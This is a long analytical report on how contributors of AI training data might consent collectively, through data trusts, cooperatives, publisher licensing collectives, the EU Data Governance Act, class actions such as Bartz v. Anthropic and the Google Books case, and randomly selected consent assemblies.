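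The professors report from conversations with authors that many who signed the clauses may not fully understand what the clauses do. These authors write about law for a living. If they miss a clause's effect, ordinary users are unlikely to understand terms they never opened.

The professors concede that publishers may never enforce the restrictions, and that German rules on standard terms may invalidate some of them. They recognise that C.H.BECK has a business to protect, and suggest that a non-exclusive training right would be enough. The publisher could then sell access to its catalogue, and authors could still support an open model if they wanted to.

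### The case for one seller

A developer that wants a billion forum comments can't negotiate with everyone who wrote them, but it can negotiate with Reddit. One contract covers the whole archive, and the seller is large enough to insist on deletion, privacy and limits on copying. Without such deals, many developers would scrape the comments, and where an exception or fair use allows that, contributors would get none of these protections. The money also pays for the servers and staff behind a service that users get for free. Publishers have edited and financed the books they license.

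These are good reasons for having a single seller, but they don't show that the seller should decide for everyone. The earlier estimate of $60 for each permission assumed that a developer had to trace a stranger. A platform has far less excuse for not asking, because it already has an account for each user and can show her a message the next time she logs in. It could put a switch in her settings, as LinkedIn has done, and follow her choice in every deal it signs. If a tenth of users switched training off, the developer would still get about nine-tenths of the archive from one seller.

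Free hosting gives a platform a fair claim to something in return, but it doesn't settle whether users have consented to AI training. A site could openly let users choose between paying a small fee and allowing training, and those who allowed it would understand the bargain. Academic authors owe their publishers less than users owe a free platform, since many weren't paid by the publisher for their articles.

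People who left a site years ago are harder to reach, but a platform can email the address on file and treat bounced messages differently from delivered ones. Sellers could do this when existing deals expire. Taylor & Francis's agreement with Microsoft runs until 2027, and HarperCollins's three-year licences start to expire around the end of that year. Both publishers could ask their authors before signing new deals.

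## Can data trusts and cooperatives represent contributors?

Contributors could pool their rights in an organization that negotiates for them, instead of waiting for platforms and publishers to ask for their consent. The organization could be a data trust, run by trustees, or a data cooperative, run by its members.

Most work on data trusts and cooperatives concerns personal data, such as medical records. Only a few groups have tried to use either form for training data, and the largest of the new collectives belong to publishers rather than to the people who write for them.

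### How a data trust works

A trust separates control of property from the benefit of it. A settlor puts property into the trust, and a trustee holds legal title and must manage the property for a beneficiary (Porcaro, 2021). Parents sometimes use a trust to leave a house to a young child.

*Bottom-up data Trusts* (2019), by the legal scholar Delacroix and the computer scientist Lawrence, is the best-known plan for applying trusts to data. People would pool their rights over their data in a trust, as both its settlors and its beneficiaries, and independent trustees would negotiate with companies under the trust's written terms. A photographer joining a website would name her trust instead of having to study the site's conditions, and the site would handle her pictures on the terms the trust had agreed.

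The trustees' duty is stricter than the ordinary duty to take reasonable care. They may take a fee, but they can't profit from the trust or let their own interests conflict with those of the beneficiaries. If a beneficiary sues, the trustees have to show that they acted properly, and a court can enforce the trust's terms. Delacroix and Lawrence think this rules out the companies that collect the data as trustees, because a platform with shareholders would have a conflict of interest, like a doctor who earns commission on the drugs she prescribes.

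They also want many trusts with different aims. One might give data to public research, another might seek the best price, and people could switch when their views changed. Because contributors disagree about how their work should be used, this suits them better than a collecting society with one policy for everyone. The artists who opposed for-profit use, for example, could join a trust that licensed only to universities.

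Being able to switch trusts protects people less in AI training, because a contributor who leaves her trust can't take her work out of a finished model. Delacroix and Lawrence treat the power to withdraw data from a company as necessary for their plan to succeed. Porcaro adds that a grant to a trust can be irrevocable, so a contributor needs to check that hers can be revoked.

Few organisations match the full description of a data trust. Aapti Institute and the Open Data Institute's *Enabling data sharing for social benefit through data trusts* (2021) surveyed 45 people who ran or worked on data trusts and similar projects. Their projects performed many of a data trust's functions but still had difficulty performing all of them.

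### Which rights can a trustee hold?

Lawyers have argued that a trust can't hold data because data isn't property. Delacroix and Lawrence reply that a trust holds rights, and that trustees already hold rights in intangible assets such as bank accounts and intellectual property. A novelist can therefore put her copyright in a trust, if she hasn't already signed it over to her publisher. But in many countries she can't transfer her moral rights, such as the right to be named as the author.

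Data-protection rights are harder to hand over. Article 80 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets people authorise a non-profit body to complain to a regulator or go to court on their behalf. It doesn't mention the rights to see their data, move it elsewhere or have it erased, and Delacroix and Lawrence conclude that people can't mandate a third party to exercise those rights without new legislation. The article also leaves out the right to object, the one Facebook users needed when Meta started training on their posts.

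Even a trustee with all these rights could not always move or erase contributors' data. The right to move data covers only data that a person provided and that the company processes on the basis of consent or contract, while Meta relies on legitimate interest for training. A company can also sometimes refuse to erase data if it has an overriding reason to keep it.

Some lawyers take a broader view of what people can delegate. A British project with choirs drew up a document that lets solo singers authorise an intermediary to exercise their data rights. The intermediary acts for each singer, as a solicitor would, and the singer keeps the rights. That may be enough for a few dozen soloists, but companies would probably demand proof of each authorisation from an organisation acting for a million people.

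### Cooperatives

The members of a cooperative elect its board, so it doesn't depend on a trustee's conscience or a judge's supervision in the way a trust does. Each member normally has one vote, which means a photographer with 50,000 pictures has no more say than one with 50. Some collecting societies, by contrast, give high earners more votes.

In 2019 Thomas Hardjono and Alex Pentland proposed running data cooperatives like credit unions, which their members own. Members would keep control of their own data, and the cooperative would owe them a duty of loyalty. Outsiders would send it approved questions and get back totals or averages, without seeing the records. In *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) classes this as putting the care and analysis of data under member ownership.

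This suits a city that wants to know how long taxi drivers wait between fares, but an AI developer usually wants the works themselves. The nearest equivalent for training is federated learning, in which a model is trained wherever the data is stored and only the resulting changes to the model leave. The files stay private, but the model still learns from them, so this doesn't help a novelist who doesn't want their work used in training at all.

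Aapti Institute and the Open Data Institute describe Driver's Seat, a driver-owned cooperative that analyses its members' data to help them work more profitably. They also studied MIDATA, a Swiss health-data cooperative whose users decide study by study whether to share their records. Neither needs an AI developer as a customer. Drivers get something useful even if nobody outside buys their data, an advantage a cooperative of poets would not have.

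### Fifteen choirs

The fullest test with training data began as an art project, *The Call*, exhibited from autumn 2024 at Serpentine, a London gallery. The artists Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst wrote a songbook and recorded 15 British community choirs singing it. They then trained choral models with researchers from the French music institute IRCAM and engineers from the AI company Stability AI. *My Voice, Your Voice, Our Voice* (Ding, Jäger and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team tried to give the singers control over later uses.

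Jennifer Ding, the project's data steward, held online meetings to explain training, and the team then surveyed the choirs. Only 4% of respondents were uncomfortable with the two artists making a model for the exhibition, but more than 25% were uncomfortable with other people training on the recordings. A single yes-or-no question would have missed this difference. The singers also cared more about credit for their choir (92%) than for themselves (34%), and some found it "dehumanising" to call their singing data.

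The team next asked singers to vote on possible licence terms through Polis, a program that groups people by how they respond to short statements. Two of the three groups opposed public sharing and commercial use, while the third was more permissive. About 80% of voters supported non-commercial sharing that credited the choirs and passed on the same terms. The poll drew more than 700 votes, but from only 37 people. Ding and colleagues mention hundreds of choristers, and if there were 300, about one in eight voted. The low turnout is surprising because these people had sung for the project and had someone to explain it to them.

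Under the terms from Serpentine (2025), licensees may train models for non-commercial art, education, research or private use, but may not extract a soloist's voice. These terms closely follow the majority's wishes. Anyone with a commercial purpose must write to Serpentine, which can refuse or set conditions. When a licence ends, the licensee must delete the recordings, but the terms don't require it to delete models trained on them. Any model a licensee publishes must carry a Creative Commons licence, which is irrevocable.

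The project's consent is strong, since the singers knew what they were recording and why, but its independence is weaker. Serpentine commissioned the exhibition and also provides the company that holds the singers' agreements, so the body protecting the recordings was among the first to benefit from them. Delacroix and Lawrence would want independent trustees. The project page, Future Art Ecosystems' *Pioneering a Trusted Data Intermediary for AI Model Training*, lists a job description for a data trustee, a position that could separate the roles. Serpentine Arts Technologies' *Choral Data 'Trust' Experiment White Paper* (2025) puts the word "trust" in quotation marks in its title, and the main legal documents that Ding and colleagues describe are an agreement and a mandate.

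No commercial developer appears as a licensee in their account. Stability AI's engineers worked on the exhibition's models, so the singers knowingly contributed to training by people from an AI company, which is different from bargaining with the company.

### Guardians of Māori speech

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, ran a competition in 2018 in which about 2,500 people recorded some 300 hours of Māori speech in ten days. It used the recordings to build speech-recognition software. Its licence is based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship. Te Hiku looks after the recordings for the people they came from and doesn't claim to own them. Outsiders need its permission to use the recordings and must use them in ways that benefit Māori.

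Te Hiku turned down the American company Lionbridge, which wanted to buy Māori speech data. It was able to refuse because it builds its own tools, with the help of a government grant of NZ$13 million over seven years. Supporters of community control can fairly cite it as a data pool whose members benefit without selling anything.

The guardian of the Māori recordings gets its authority from the northern tribes it serves as well as from the people who made the recordings. This gives it a better claim to protect a language than a company that only collected the files. But Māori speakers live all over New Zealand, and a speaker from another tribe might prefer to have the recordings used in every phone. A guardian that answers to a community can correctly judge what most of the community wants and still override some contributors.

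The refusal also had a limited effect because Te Hiku controlled the best recordings of Māori but not the others. In 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech-recognition model that could transcribe Māori because its training data, collected from the web, included some Māori speech. Te Hiku's staff objected that nobody had asked the speakers.

### Collectives of publishers

Developers have been more interested in pools like RSL Collective, a non-profit that maintains Really Simple Licensing, a standard for stating a website's terms in a file that crawlers read. According to RSL Collective's *written evidence (AIC0023)* to the British parliament, a site can stay visible in ordinary search while reserving or licensing other uses, including training. This could improve on older signals, which often didn't let sites distinguish refusing free use from refusing all use.

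The collective also negotiates for its members, who join for free and can still make their own deals. WAN-IFRA's *RSL's AI use compensation plan for news* (2026) quotes Boyden, a representative of the collective, as saying that AI companies "don't need to do 100,000 separate content deals." In late 2025 Digiday reported that AI companies had yet to comply with the standard.

In November 2026, the non-profit Internet Licensing Collective launched with Yahoo as its first customer. More than 3,000 media brands and publishers take part, and an AI company can buy one licence covering all of them, according to *非営利のAIライセンス組織「ILC」が正式発足、初のパートナーに米ヤフー* (久遠, 2026). *The Internet Licensing Collective Pays Publisher For AI Usage* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that Yahoo will pay publishers when its answer tool, Scout, uses their content in a response. The payment depends on how much content Scout uses and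 whether it credits the publisher, according to *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model* (Deck, 2026).

This is a sale to a large technology company, which the choirs and Te Hiku haven't made. But it covers articles that a tool looks up to answer a question, so it doesn't show how a collective would divide money paid for training. 久遠 also reports a forecast by the consultancy Mather Economics that collective licensing could be worth 15% to 35% of AI companies' revenue, though one customer is slim evidence for that.

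These collectives are not cooperatives of contributors. RSL Collective's featured supporters include Reddit, Stack Overflow and Medium, whose users wrote most of what the companies would license. Boyden says the collective's allegiance is to the publishers it works with, so a Reddit user gains no vote and no share when Reddit joins. Yahoo is both a featured supporter of RSL Collective and the Internet Licensing Collective's first customer, and a company that both buys and sells licenses has some reason to want low prices.

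### The EU's rules for data intermediaries

The EU's Data Governance Act, which has applied since September 2023, regulates services that connect people who have data with those who want to use it. A provider must notify a national authority before it starts and run the service through a separate legal entity. It can't use the data for its own purposes, and if it serves individuals, it must act in their best interests. The Act specifically covers data cooperatives, which can negotiate terms for their members before the members agree to share anything.

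These are sensible protections against capture, but the Act excludes services that focus on copyright-protected content. It would cover a cooperative that handled voice recordings or health records, but not one that licensed novels, which might instead count as a collecting society. Forum posts can fall into both categories, so a cooperative of forum users would need legal advice on which rules applied.

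Few organisations have taken up the role. The European Commission's public register listed a few dozen providers at most in 2025, in a union of about 450 million people. In November 2025 the Commission proposed moving the rules into another law, the Data Act, and loosening them. Registration would become voluntary, and a provider could keep its intermediary work apart from its other business without setting up a separate company. These changes would save a small cooperative money, but they would also make it easier for a big platform to run an intermediary within the same company, which is the conflict of interest that Delacroix and Lawrence wanted independent trustees to avoid.

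### Who joins, and who pays

A contributor who signs a trust's terms or joins a cooperative has shown that she wants it to act for her. If the terms name AI training and let her leave, the trust or cooperative passes the test of legitimacy more easily than any platform. But it can consent only for its members, and joining takes effort. Factiva, the news database owned by Dow Jones, spent two years asking its 30,000 publishers to opt in to AI licensing, and about 5,000 had done so, according to Digiday. Those publishers are businesses with a commercial relationship to Factiva, so people who once posted on a gardening forum would probably join at a lower rate.

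The members are also unlikely to be typical of contributors, because people who join a body that sells licences tend to be willing to sell, and those who join one that refuses tend to be opposed. Each body may represent its members accurately, but a developer can't assume that other contributors share their views.

Running costs affect which contributors can organise. Suppose a cooperative of 5,000 people spends $200,000 a year, or $40 per member, on a manager, legal advice and accounts. An author who received $2,500 for a three-year licence in the HarperCollins deal could easily afford that. A Reddit user's share of the site's licensing income would have been about 66 cents in the first year, so she would lose money by joining. A cooperative with the same costs would need only 20 cents from each member if it could recruit a million Reddit users.

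Until they reach that size, these bodies need money from somewhere else. Grants paid for much of the work with the choirs, as well as Te Hiku's language tools. A grant lets a body turn down a bad offer, but it usually runs out, and the body must still look after the recordings. Money from a developer lasts only as long as the developer is satisfied. The safest source is probably a fixed percentage of licence income, which members can see and vote on, with public money to cover the years before that income starts.

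Holding trustees to account also costs money. Delacroix and Lawrence concede that a strict duty may not help beneficiaries much if a careless trustee can't pay for the harm. They raise compulsory insurance, public funding and a professional regulator as possibilities but don't settle who would pay. A single contributor is unlikely to sue over a $20 loss, so court supervision will matter mostly when the sums are large or many beneficiaries act together. Voting out a cooperative's board is cheaper, but the choirs' poll suggests that few members may take part.

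### Why a developer can do without a small pool

Price is the harder problem, because a developer decides what to pay a pool by comparing its model with and without the pool's data, and for most small pools the difference is tiny. Suppose that each doubling of its training text is worth $100 million to a developer, and that all text is equally useful. Losing a pool that holds a share *s* of the text then costs the developer $100 million × log₂(1 / (1 − *s*)). The example is invented, but extra data does generally bring diminishing returns.

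| Pool's share of the text | Most the developer would pay | Per 1% of the text |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1.45 million | $1.45 million |
| 10% | $15.2 million | $1.52 million |
| 50% | $100 million | $2.0 million |
| 90% | $332 million | $3.7 million |

A pool with 1% of the text and 50,000 members could get at most $29 per member, before costs. It can threaten to withhold its text, but the loss would hardly affect the developer. A pool with 90% of the text gets two and a half times as much for each piece of text as a pool with 1%, because the developer can't build much of a model from the remaining 10%.

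Scarce material can give a small group bargaining power. A cooperative of a few hundred court interpreters might hold the only good recordings of legal testimony in a particular language, which could give it more influence over a developer than a million forum users would have. But a developer may accept worse data that it can collect for free, as Whisper's Māori transcription illustrates. Where the law already lets developers copy works for free, a pool has the same difficulty charging for them as a collecting society does.

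The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026) reports that training is becoming less common in licensing deals, so a pool formed now to sell training rights may find fewer customers. Google has been expanding its own scheme for paying publishers, according to Davies and Guaglione's *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers* (2026). A publisher that Google will pay directly has less reason to hold out for a collective deal. Scott Purcell, who co-founded the independent publisher Man of Many, says in AdNews' *AI licensing isn't a life raft for the publishing industry* (2026) that deals like News Corp's with OpenAI are outliers.

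Competition among the data trusts that Delacroix and Lawrence propose would weaken contributors' bargaining power, because a developer could buy from the cheaper of two trusts with similar photographs. Delacroix and Lawrence expect a successful trust to control more data and deliver more for its members, which gives people a reason to join the biggest. If most did, contributors would gain bargaining power but lose much of the choice between trusts that made the plan attractive.

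### Joining forces

Supporters answer that small pools can bargain together. Garrido-Merchán draws on the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how fishing communities and farmers manage shared resources. She found that lasting arrangements for large systems tend to be nested, with local groups making local decisions and wider bodies handling shared concerns. Under this model, each data cooperative could decide whether to license its data and for what purposes, and a federation could negotiate the price for those that agreed.

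On the same invented figures, ten cooperatives that each held 5% of the text could get up to $74 million in total by selling separately and $100 million by selling together. If two of them refused to license for profit, the other eight could still get up to $74 million together, compared with $59 million separately. A federation can respect some refusals and still get a better price. The gain is modest until the federation covers most of the text, and contributors are far from that.

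Federation brings back some familiar problems. A member of a cooperative that belongs to a federation is two steps away from the person signing the contract, as British writers are with the Copyright Licensing Agency. A federation with 90% of a market would also draw scrutiny from competition authorities, which have investigated music societies for abusing that kind of position. Garrido-Merchán lists free-riding as another risk. If a federation pressures developers into offering everyone better terms, a contributor who never joined gets them too, without paying the $40 for membership.

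Delacroix and Lawrence consider a quicker way to reach people who never join. Governments could assign them to publicly funded default trusts and remind them often that they can switch or leave. They urge great caution, because the scheme is paternalistic and depends on people being able to leave easily. It would also give up the explicit consent that makes a trust attractive. A gardener who stopped posting in 2015 could have trustees she had never heard of, just as a novelist outside a collecting society can have her work licensed without knowing it. Unlike the novelist, the gardener would have trustees who owed her undivided loyalty and would have to justify their conduct in court if she learned of the trust and sued.

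## Can a class action or an assembly chosen by lot speak for the absent?

Default trustees would be new, but in American class actions strangers already act for people who never appointed them. A more recent proposal would let a group of people chosen by lot make decisions about data.

### How a class action binds people who never joined

Suppose a company overcharges a million customers by $30 each. Nobody would pay a lawyer to recover $30, so the company keeps $30 million. A class action lets one customer, the named plaintiff, sue for all of them.

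Rule 23 of the federal court rules sets the conditions for a class action. The class must be too large for its members to sue together in the ordinary way, the members must have important questions in common, and the named plaintiffs' claims must be typical of the class. The named plaintiffs and their lawyers must also protect everyone else's interests, a requirement called adequacy of representation. In suits for money, members must get the best notice practicable and a chance to opt out and sue on their own. Members who do nothing are bound by the outcome.

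Whether a class action can legitimately speak for absent members depends mostly on whether the people who bring it adequately represent them. In *Hansberry v. Lee* (1940), a Black family had bought a house in a part of Chicago where owners had agreed not to sell to Black people. The Illinois courts held that an earlier class suit had already upheld the agreement and bound the family. The Supreme Court disagreed, because people who had sued to enforce the agreement couldn't represent people who wanted to resist it. By the same reasoning, an author who wants a good price for AI training can't represent one who would refuse at any price.

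Most class actions that survive the early stages end in a settlement. The people who negotiate it have no reason to challenge it, since the company wants to pay little and the class's lawyers want their fee. A judge therefore has to hold a hearing and find the settlement "fair, reasonable, and adequate" before approving it, as Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* explains.

### Why a judge rejected the Google Books settlement

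Google began scanning library books in 2004 and showing short extracts in search results without asking the authors. The Authors Guild and several publishers sued in 2005. They reached a settlement that would have let Google sell online access to whole books, passing 63% of the revenue to rights holders through a new registry. Google would have needed the rights holder's agreement for books still on sale, but could have sold access to out-of-print books unless the rights holder objected.

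Judge Denny Chin rejected the Google Books settlement in March 2011. The suit was about scanning and extracts, but he objected that the settlement would create a "forward-looking business arrangement" giving Google rights over entire books without their owners' permission. About 6,800 class members had opted out, a number he thought extremely high. Academic authors told him that they mostly wanted readers and that the Authors Guild's commercial writers didn't share their interests. He took seriously the concern that the academics weren't adequately represented. He also thought Congress, rather than private companies and associations, should decide who looks after books whose owners can't be found.

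Chin suggested that an opt-in settlement would answer many of the objections. But it would have left out the untraceable authors, whose books only Google would have had permission to sell under the proposed settlement.

Rejecting the settlement had a real downside for authors. The parties never agreed on a replacement for the whole class, and Google later persuaded the courts that its scanning was fair use, so it owed the authors nothing for it. An author whose book had been out of print for thirty years kept her right to decide, but Google could scan the book without her permission.

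### What Bartz v. Anthropic settled

The novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued the AI company Anthropic in 2024. The judge, William Alsup, found that training on books was legal but that Anthropic had wrongly acquired millions of them from pirate websites, according to the Associated Press's *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement over the pirated books.

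Alsup has since retired, and his successor, Araceli Martínez-Olguín, approved the settlement on 20 July 2026. Her reasons are in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). Class members give up their claims over Anthropic's past pirating and copying of their books, but keep any claims about what its models produce and about anything it did from 25 August 2025 onwards. Anthropic must destroy the pirated files. It has told the court that it didn't use the pirated collections to train any model it has released commercially.

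The settlement doesn't license future training, as Canadian Lawyer's *Anthropic to fork over US$1.5 billion in watershed settlement with authors* points out, and this is its main difference from the Google Books settlement. An author who never heard of the Anthropic case has lost a claim for money over past conduct, but the company can't use her silence as permission to train on her next book, or on the same book again. The settlement also pays about $3,000 a work, around ten times the most that the Google settlement offered for a book.

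One objector complained that the release was too narrow because it covered only past conduct. Martínez-Olguín replied that a narrow release helps the class. Others asked her to set up a licensing scheme or order Anthropic to delete its models, and she said the settlement could not provide either.

### Who was in the class

The settlement covers 482,460 listed works. Anthropic reportedly downloaded about 7 million copies of books, according to the Authors Guild, though many were duplicates. To qualify, a book needed an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent. Its owner must also have registered it with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic downloaded it or within three months of publication.

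Registration lets an owner claim statutory damages of $200 to $150,000 a work without proving a loss. Those damages made the case worth a lawyer's time. Hardly any forum users register their posts, so a case like this one would do nothing for most contributors.

Several Italian publishers, including Garzanti and Longanesi, asked the court to widen the class. The judge overruled them, partly because people outside a class have no standing to object to its settlement. Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026) notes that the most substantial objections came from such outsiders. They get nothing from the settlement but can still sue Anthropic themselves.

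### Who heard, and who answered

The settlement administrator collected addresses from more than 170 publishers, writers' organisations, the Copyright Office and commercial databases. It sent letters and emails to 594,945 people and companies, then sent reminders. Class Counsel's *Status Report* (2026), which the class's lawyers filed in September, gives the final number of claims.

| | Works | Share of the list |
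|---|---|---|
| On the list | 482,460 | 100% |
| At least one notice didn't come back | 480,114 | 99.5% |
| Claimed | 449,731 | 93.2% |
| Opted out on time | 1,802 | 0.4% |
| Neither claimed nor opted out | about 30,900 | 6.4% |

These numbers are remarkably high for a class action, where often fewer than one in ten people file a claim. They show that a determined search can reach most of the people behind half a million published books, which is evidence against the claim that contacting authors on this scale is impossible.

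The figures make the process look slightly better than it was because they count works rather than people. A book counts as notified even if only its publisher got the letter, and as claimed even if the publisher claimed it and the author did nothing. Notices to 506,194 recipients, 85% of the total, didn't come back.

A high claim rate doesn't show that authors approved of the settlement, because once the opt-out deadline had passed, an author who hated it could either claim about $3,000 a work or leave the money to others. Opting out made sense mainly for people who could afford to sue. According to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026), there were 350 valid opt-outs, about seven in every 10,000 recipients, and around 100 authors and publishers who opted out have since filed their own suits.

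Because the release was opt-out, an owner who did nothing gave up her claim against Anthropic. Payment was opt-in, so she received no money unless someone else claimed the book and named her. Unclaimed money goes to the people who did claim, not back to Anthropic, so they get about 7% more per book than they would if every remaining owner had come forward. This is a milder version of the problem with outsiders' shares under Spain's draft decree.

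The court excused some people who missed the opt-out deadline of 9 February 2026, but not all. Donald Passman, an entertainment lawyer in Beverly Hills, asked to leave the settlement on 30 June. The administrator had written to him three times at his correct address, and the judge refused. Laura Esquivel, the Mexican novelist, heard about the settlement from a friend the day after the deadline. She doesn't read English, said she got no Spanish translation, and had a stroke before she could send the form. The judge let her out, along with her nephew and co-author Jordi Castells. The settlement's website is in English and French. Other Spanish-speaking authors may have been just as confused and had no friend to tell them about the settlement.

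Seven objectors spoke at the hearing in May, most for two minutes each, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Final approval of class settlement hearing in Bartz v. Anthropic recap* (2026). One said he wasn't asking to stop the settlement, "just for sufficient information to make an informed choice", Courthouse News reported. The judge responded to such complaints by saying that the notice gave the range of possible damages and both options, and that the court had reviewed its wording several times.

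### Splitting the money with publishers

For most books still under a publishing contract, the author and publisher each get half. If the rights have returned to the author, she gets everything. Educational works have no default split and follow their contracts. If claimants can't settle a dispute themselves, a court-appointed special master decides, with no appeal.

Writer Beware calls the equal split between author and publisher somewhat arbitrary. The split comes from a common clause in publishing contracts about sharing the proceeds of copyright suits. Bloomsbury has 14,087 titles on the list, which could bring it about $21 million before fees. One writer complained that she lost payments for three books because her publisher never registered them, and that the publisher would still take half the money for the two it did register.

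American courts worry about conflicts like this inside a class. In 1997 the Supreme Court rejected a class for an asbestos settlement partly because the same plaintiffs had bargained for both people who were already ill and people who might fall ill decades later. In *Bartz* the three class representatives, all authors or companies owned by authors, also represented publishers. Their lawyers proposed a working group of authors and publishers to advise on dividing the fund, with help from the Authors Guild and the publishers' trade association, according to Publishers Weekly's *Anthropic Agrees to Pay $1.5 Billion to Settle Copyright Lawsuit*.

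That's a reasonable way to handle a conflict, and better than the secrecy of many licensing deals, but nobody asked the authors to vote on the split.

### The lawyers' share

Fees worried both judges. Alsup had declined to give even preliminary approval at the first hearing in September 2025, when the lawyers had no final list of works or claims process. He also distrusted the extra law firms that had become involved, and ruled that only the firms he had appointed could be paid from the fund.

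The class's lawyers first asked for $300 million, then for $187.5 million. Martínez-Olguín compared the second request with the value of their time at normal rates, about $27 million, and concluded that it would be a windfall. She awarded $101.6 million, or 6.8% of the fund, which comes to about $2,950 an hour including work the lawyers still expect to do. She withheld a tenth of the award until they account for the payments. Reducing the lawyers' fee added about $190 to the payment for each claimed work. She also cut the award to each class representative from $50,000 to $15,000.

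No class member appealed in time. Two groups of law firms that the court had left out of the fee award appealed, but only over fees, so both sides agree that the settlement is in force.

The first payments, of $2,203.56 a work, were due in the week of 23 November 2026, and Faisal (2026) reported in *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* that they had started to arrive. Payments are on hold for works whose claimants still disagree. The remaining 30% or so of each work's payment will follow Anthropic's last payment to the fund, $450 million plus interest, which the Authors Guild says is due 30 days after the company's stock market listing. Anthropic listed in November, so the fund should receive the money before the end of December. Based on the final number of claims, each work should earn about $3,060 in total, before interest.

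### An assembly chosen by lot

A class action begins after the harm. *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a "consent assembly" decide beforehand for everyone affected by a use of data. The method comes from the citizens' assemblies that advise governments.

1. A regulator or a company submits a written request that explains the planned use, the reasons for it and its likely effects.
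2. A neutral organiser, such as a data protection authority, invites people at random. Citizens' assemblies typically send 10,000 to 30,000 invitations.
3. From those who accept, a second lottery picks perhaps 30 to 200 members who match the population in age, sex, income and so on. The organiser may also balance their attitudes to privacy.
4. Members hear from companies, lawyers, regulators and campaigners, and question them.
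5. They deliberate in small groups and together, with a neutral facilitator, and can negotiate terms.
6. They accept, reject, or accept on conditions. Kyi and her colleagues suggest passing on only recommendations that at least 75% of members support.
7. When the technology or the law changes, a new assembly with new members looks at the question again.

Individuals could still opt out of the assembly's decision. To limit the number of assemblies, each would consider a purpose, such as training image generators, and then set more specific conditions by type of company and data.

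### The start-up and the photographs

Kyi and colleagues work through a hypothetical case. A start-up offers several online platforms money for the images their users have uploaded. It would take images only from users who agreed to "sharing data with third parties". Many of those users signed up before image generators existed, some have deleted their accounts, and the photographs show friends who never had accounts. The platforms are getting bad press and are unsure of the law, so they request an assembly.

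The data protection authority surveys several thousand people, then randomly picks some who have uploaded photographs to the platforms and some who haven't, and invites them to an assembly. It also runs a separate assembly of women and racialised people, whom AI systems have often treated badly. The start-up and the platforms explain their plans, and independent lawyers and engineers explain the rules and the risks. Members ask how training works, what the model could produce and what safeguards there are.

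The assembly says no. It decides that an old agreement to share data doesn't cover a technology the users couldn't have foreseen. The start-up may come back and ask about images people uploaded after they knew about generative AI.

Kyi and colleagues invented this case, including the refusal, using a method they call speculative design. An outside expert on citizens' assemblies checked that the procedure was realistic, but the case is not evidence that real people would refuse or that a platform would obey them. It is useful as a specification that somebody could now test.

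### How well do real assemblies match the public?

Real citizens' assemblies usually reach broad agreement. Kyi and colleagues cite a study in which 75% of proposals won the support of more than nine in ten members. Agreement among members doesn't show that the public agrees with them. The best check is a referendum on the same subject, which a few governments have held.

| Assembly | Members in favour | Voters in favour |
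|---|---|---|
| Ireland, same-sex marriage | 79% (2013) | 62% (2015) |
| Ireland, abortion | 64% (2017) | 66% (2018) |
| Ireland, a lower minimum age for presidents | 50% (2013) | 27% (2015) |
| Ontario, a new voting system | 92% (2007) | 37% (2007) |

The comparison is rough. The Irish body that met in 2013 included politicians as well as citizens. The 64% on abortion is the share of members who wanted to allow it for any reason, while the referendum asked whether to repeal the constitutional ban. Governments also choose which recommendations go to a vote, so these cases aren't a fair sample.

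The assemblies picked the losing side in two of four votes, and the gap between members and voters in Ontario was very large. The Ontario members had spent months studying voting systems, and most voters hadn't. If accuracy means matching what people would choose if informed, the members may have been right, but nobody can check this by asking uninformed voters. An organiser could get better evidence by running two assemblies on the same question, with different members and experts, and seeing whether they agreed.

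Low turnout among the people invited is another weakness. If 20,000 people get a letter and 600 accept, the lottery can balance the 600 by age and income, but it can't easily correct for their unusual willingness to spend weekends discussing data.

### Do governments follow the advice?

Assemblies can sometimes speak for the absent, as with Ireland's marriage and abortion referendums. Kyi and colleagues point out that an assembly's decisions often aren't binding. In Ireland, a parliamentary committee reviews them, and the government has to respond and give reasons for any it rejects.

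France's citizens' convention on climate made 149 proposals in 2020. President Macron had promised to pass them on without a filter, but he immediately dropped three, and the government and parliament weakened or abandoned many others. When the members met again in 2021, they rated the government's treatment of their work about 3 out of 10 on average.

The conditions an assembly sets are especially easy to lose. An Irish assembly on gender equality wanted the constitution to oblige the state to support people who care for others. The government put a weaker wording to voters in 2024, and about 74% of them rejected it. A consent assembly that said "yes, if the developer deletes the images after a year" would face a similar risk, because the developer would be keen to use the consent and somebody else would have to enforce the condition. It would be safer for the consent to lapse automatically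 if the developer broke the condition.

### Everyone, or only the contributors?

Who counts in a class action is clear, because the class is the people who own the claim, but an assembly's organiser has to decide this.

An assembly drawn from the whole public would include few people who make a living from writing, art or music. If 3% of adults earn money from such work, a panel of 100 would have about three of them. The other 97 may like cheap AI tools and lose nothing if novelists go unpaid. They have a legitimate interest in how AI develops, but they would be giving away someone else's property. But a panel drawn only from working artists would leave out the friends in the photographs.

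Kyi and colleagues note that the usual rules of citizens' assemblies exclude anyone with a personal or professional interest in the matter. This sensibly keeps politicians off a panel on electoral reform, but with training data it could exclude every professional photographer from a decision about photographs.

They propose holding extra assemblies for groups with special concerns. For AI training, it would probably be sensible to let the public decide about privacy and contributors decide about their work, and to require approval from both. But contributors disagree among themselves, so the rule that 75% of an assembly must agree matters a great deal. Suppose 60% of contributors would accept a licence if informed. A random panel of 100 would contain 75 or more of them about one time in a thousand, so unless deliberation changed minds, the panel would almost never recommend either accepting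 or refusing the licence. Whether training went ahead would then depend on the rule that applied when the assembly failed to agree.

Small panels are riskier. With the same 60%, a council of 15 would reach the threshold by luck about one time in eleven.

### Can a sample give up someone else's right?

A vote of everyone affected can't waive an individual's right, and a vote of a hundred of them has even less authority to do so, since the rest had no vote. Kyi and colleagues compare their assemblies to parliaments and trade unions, where people also let others decide. But citizens can vote a parliament out and workers choose to join a union, whereas nobody can remove an assembly that has already disbanded.

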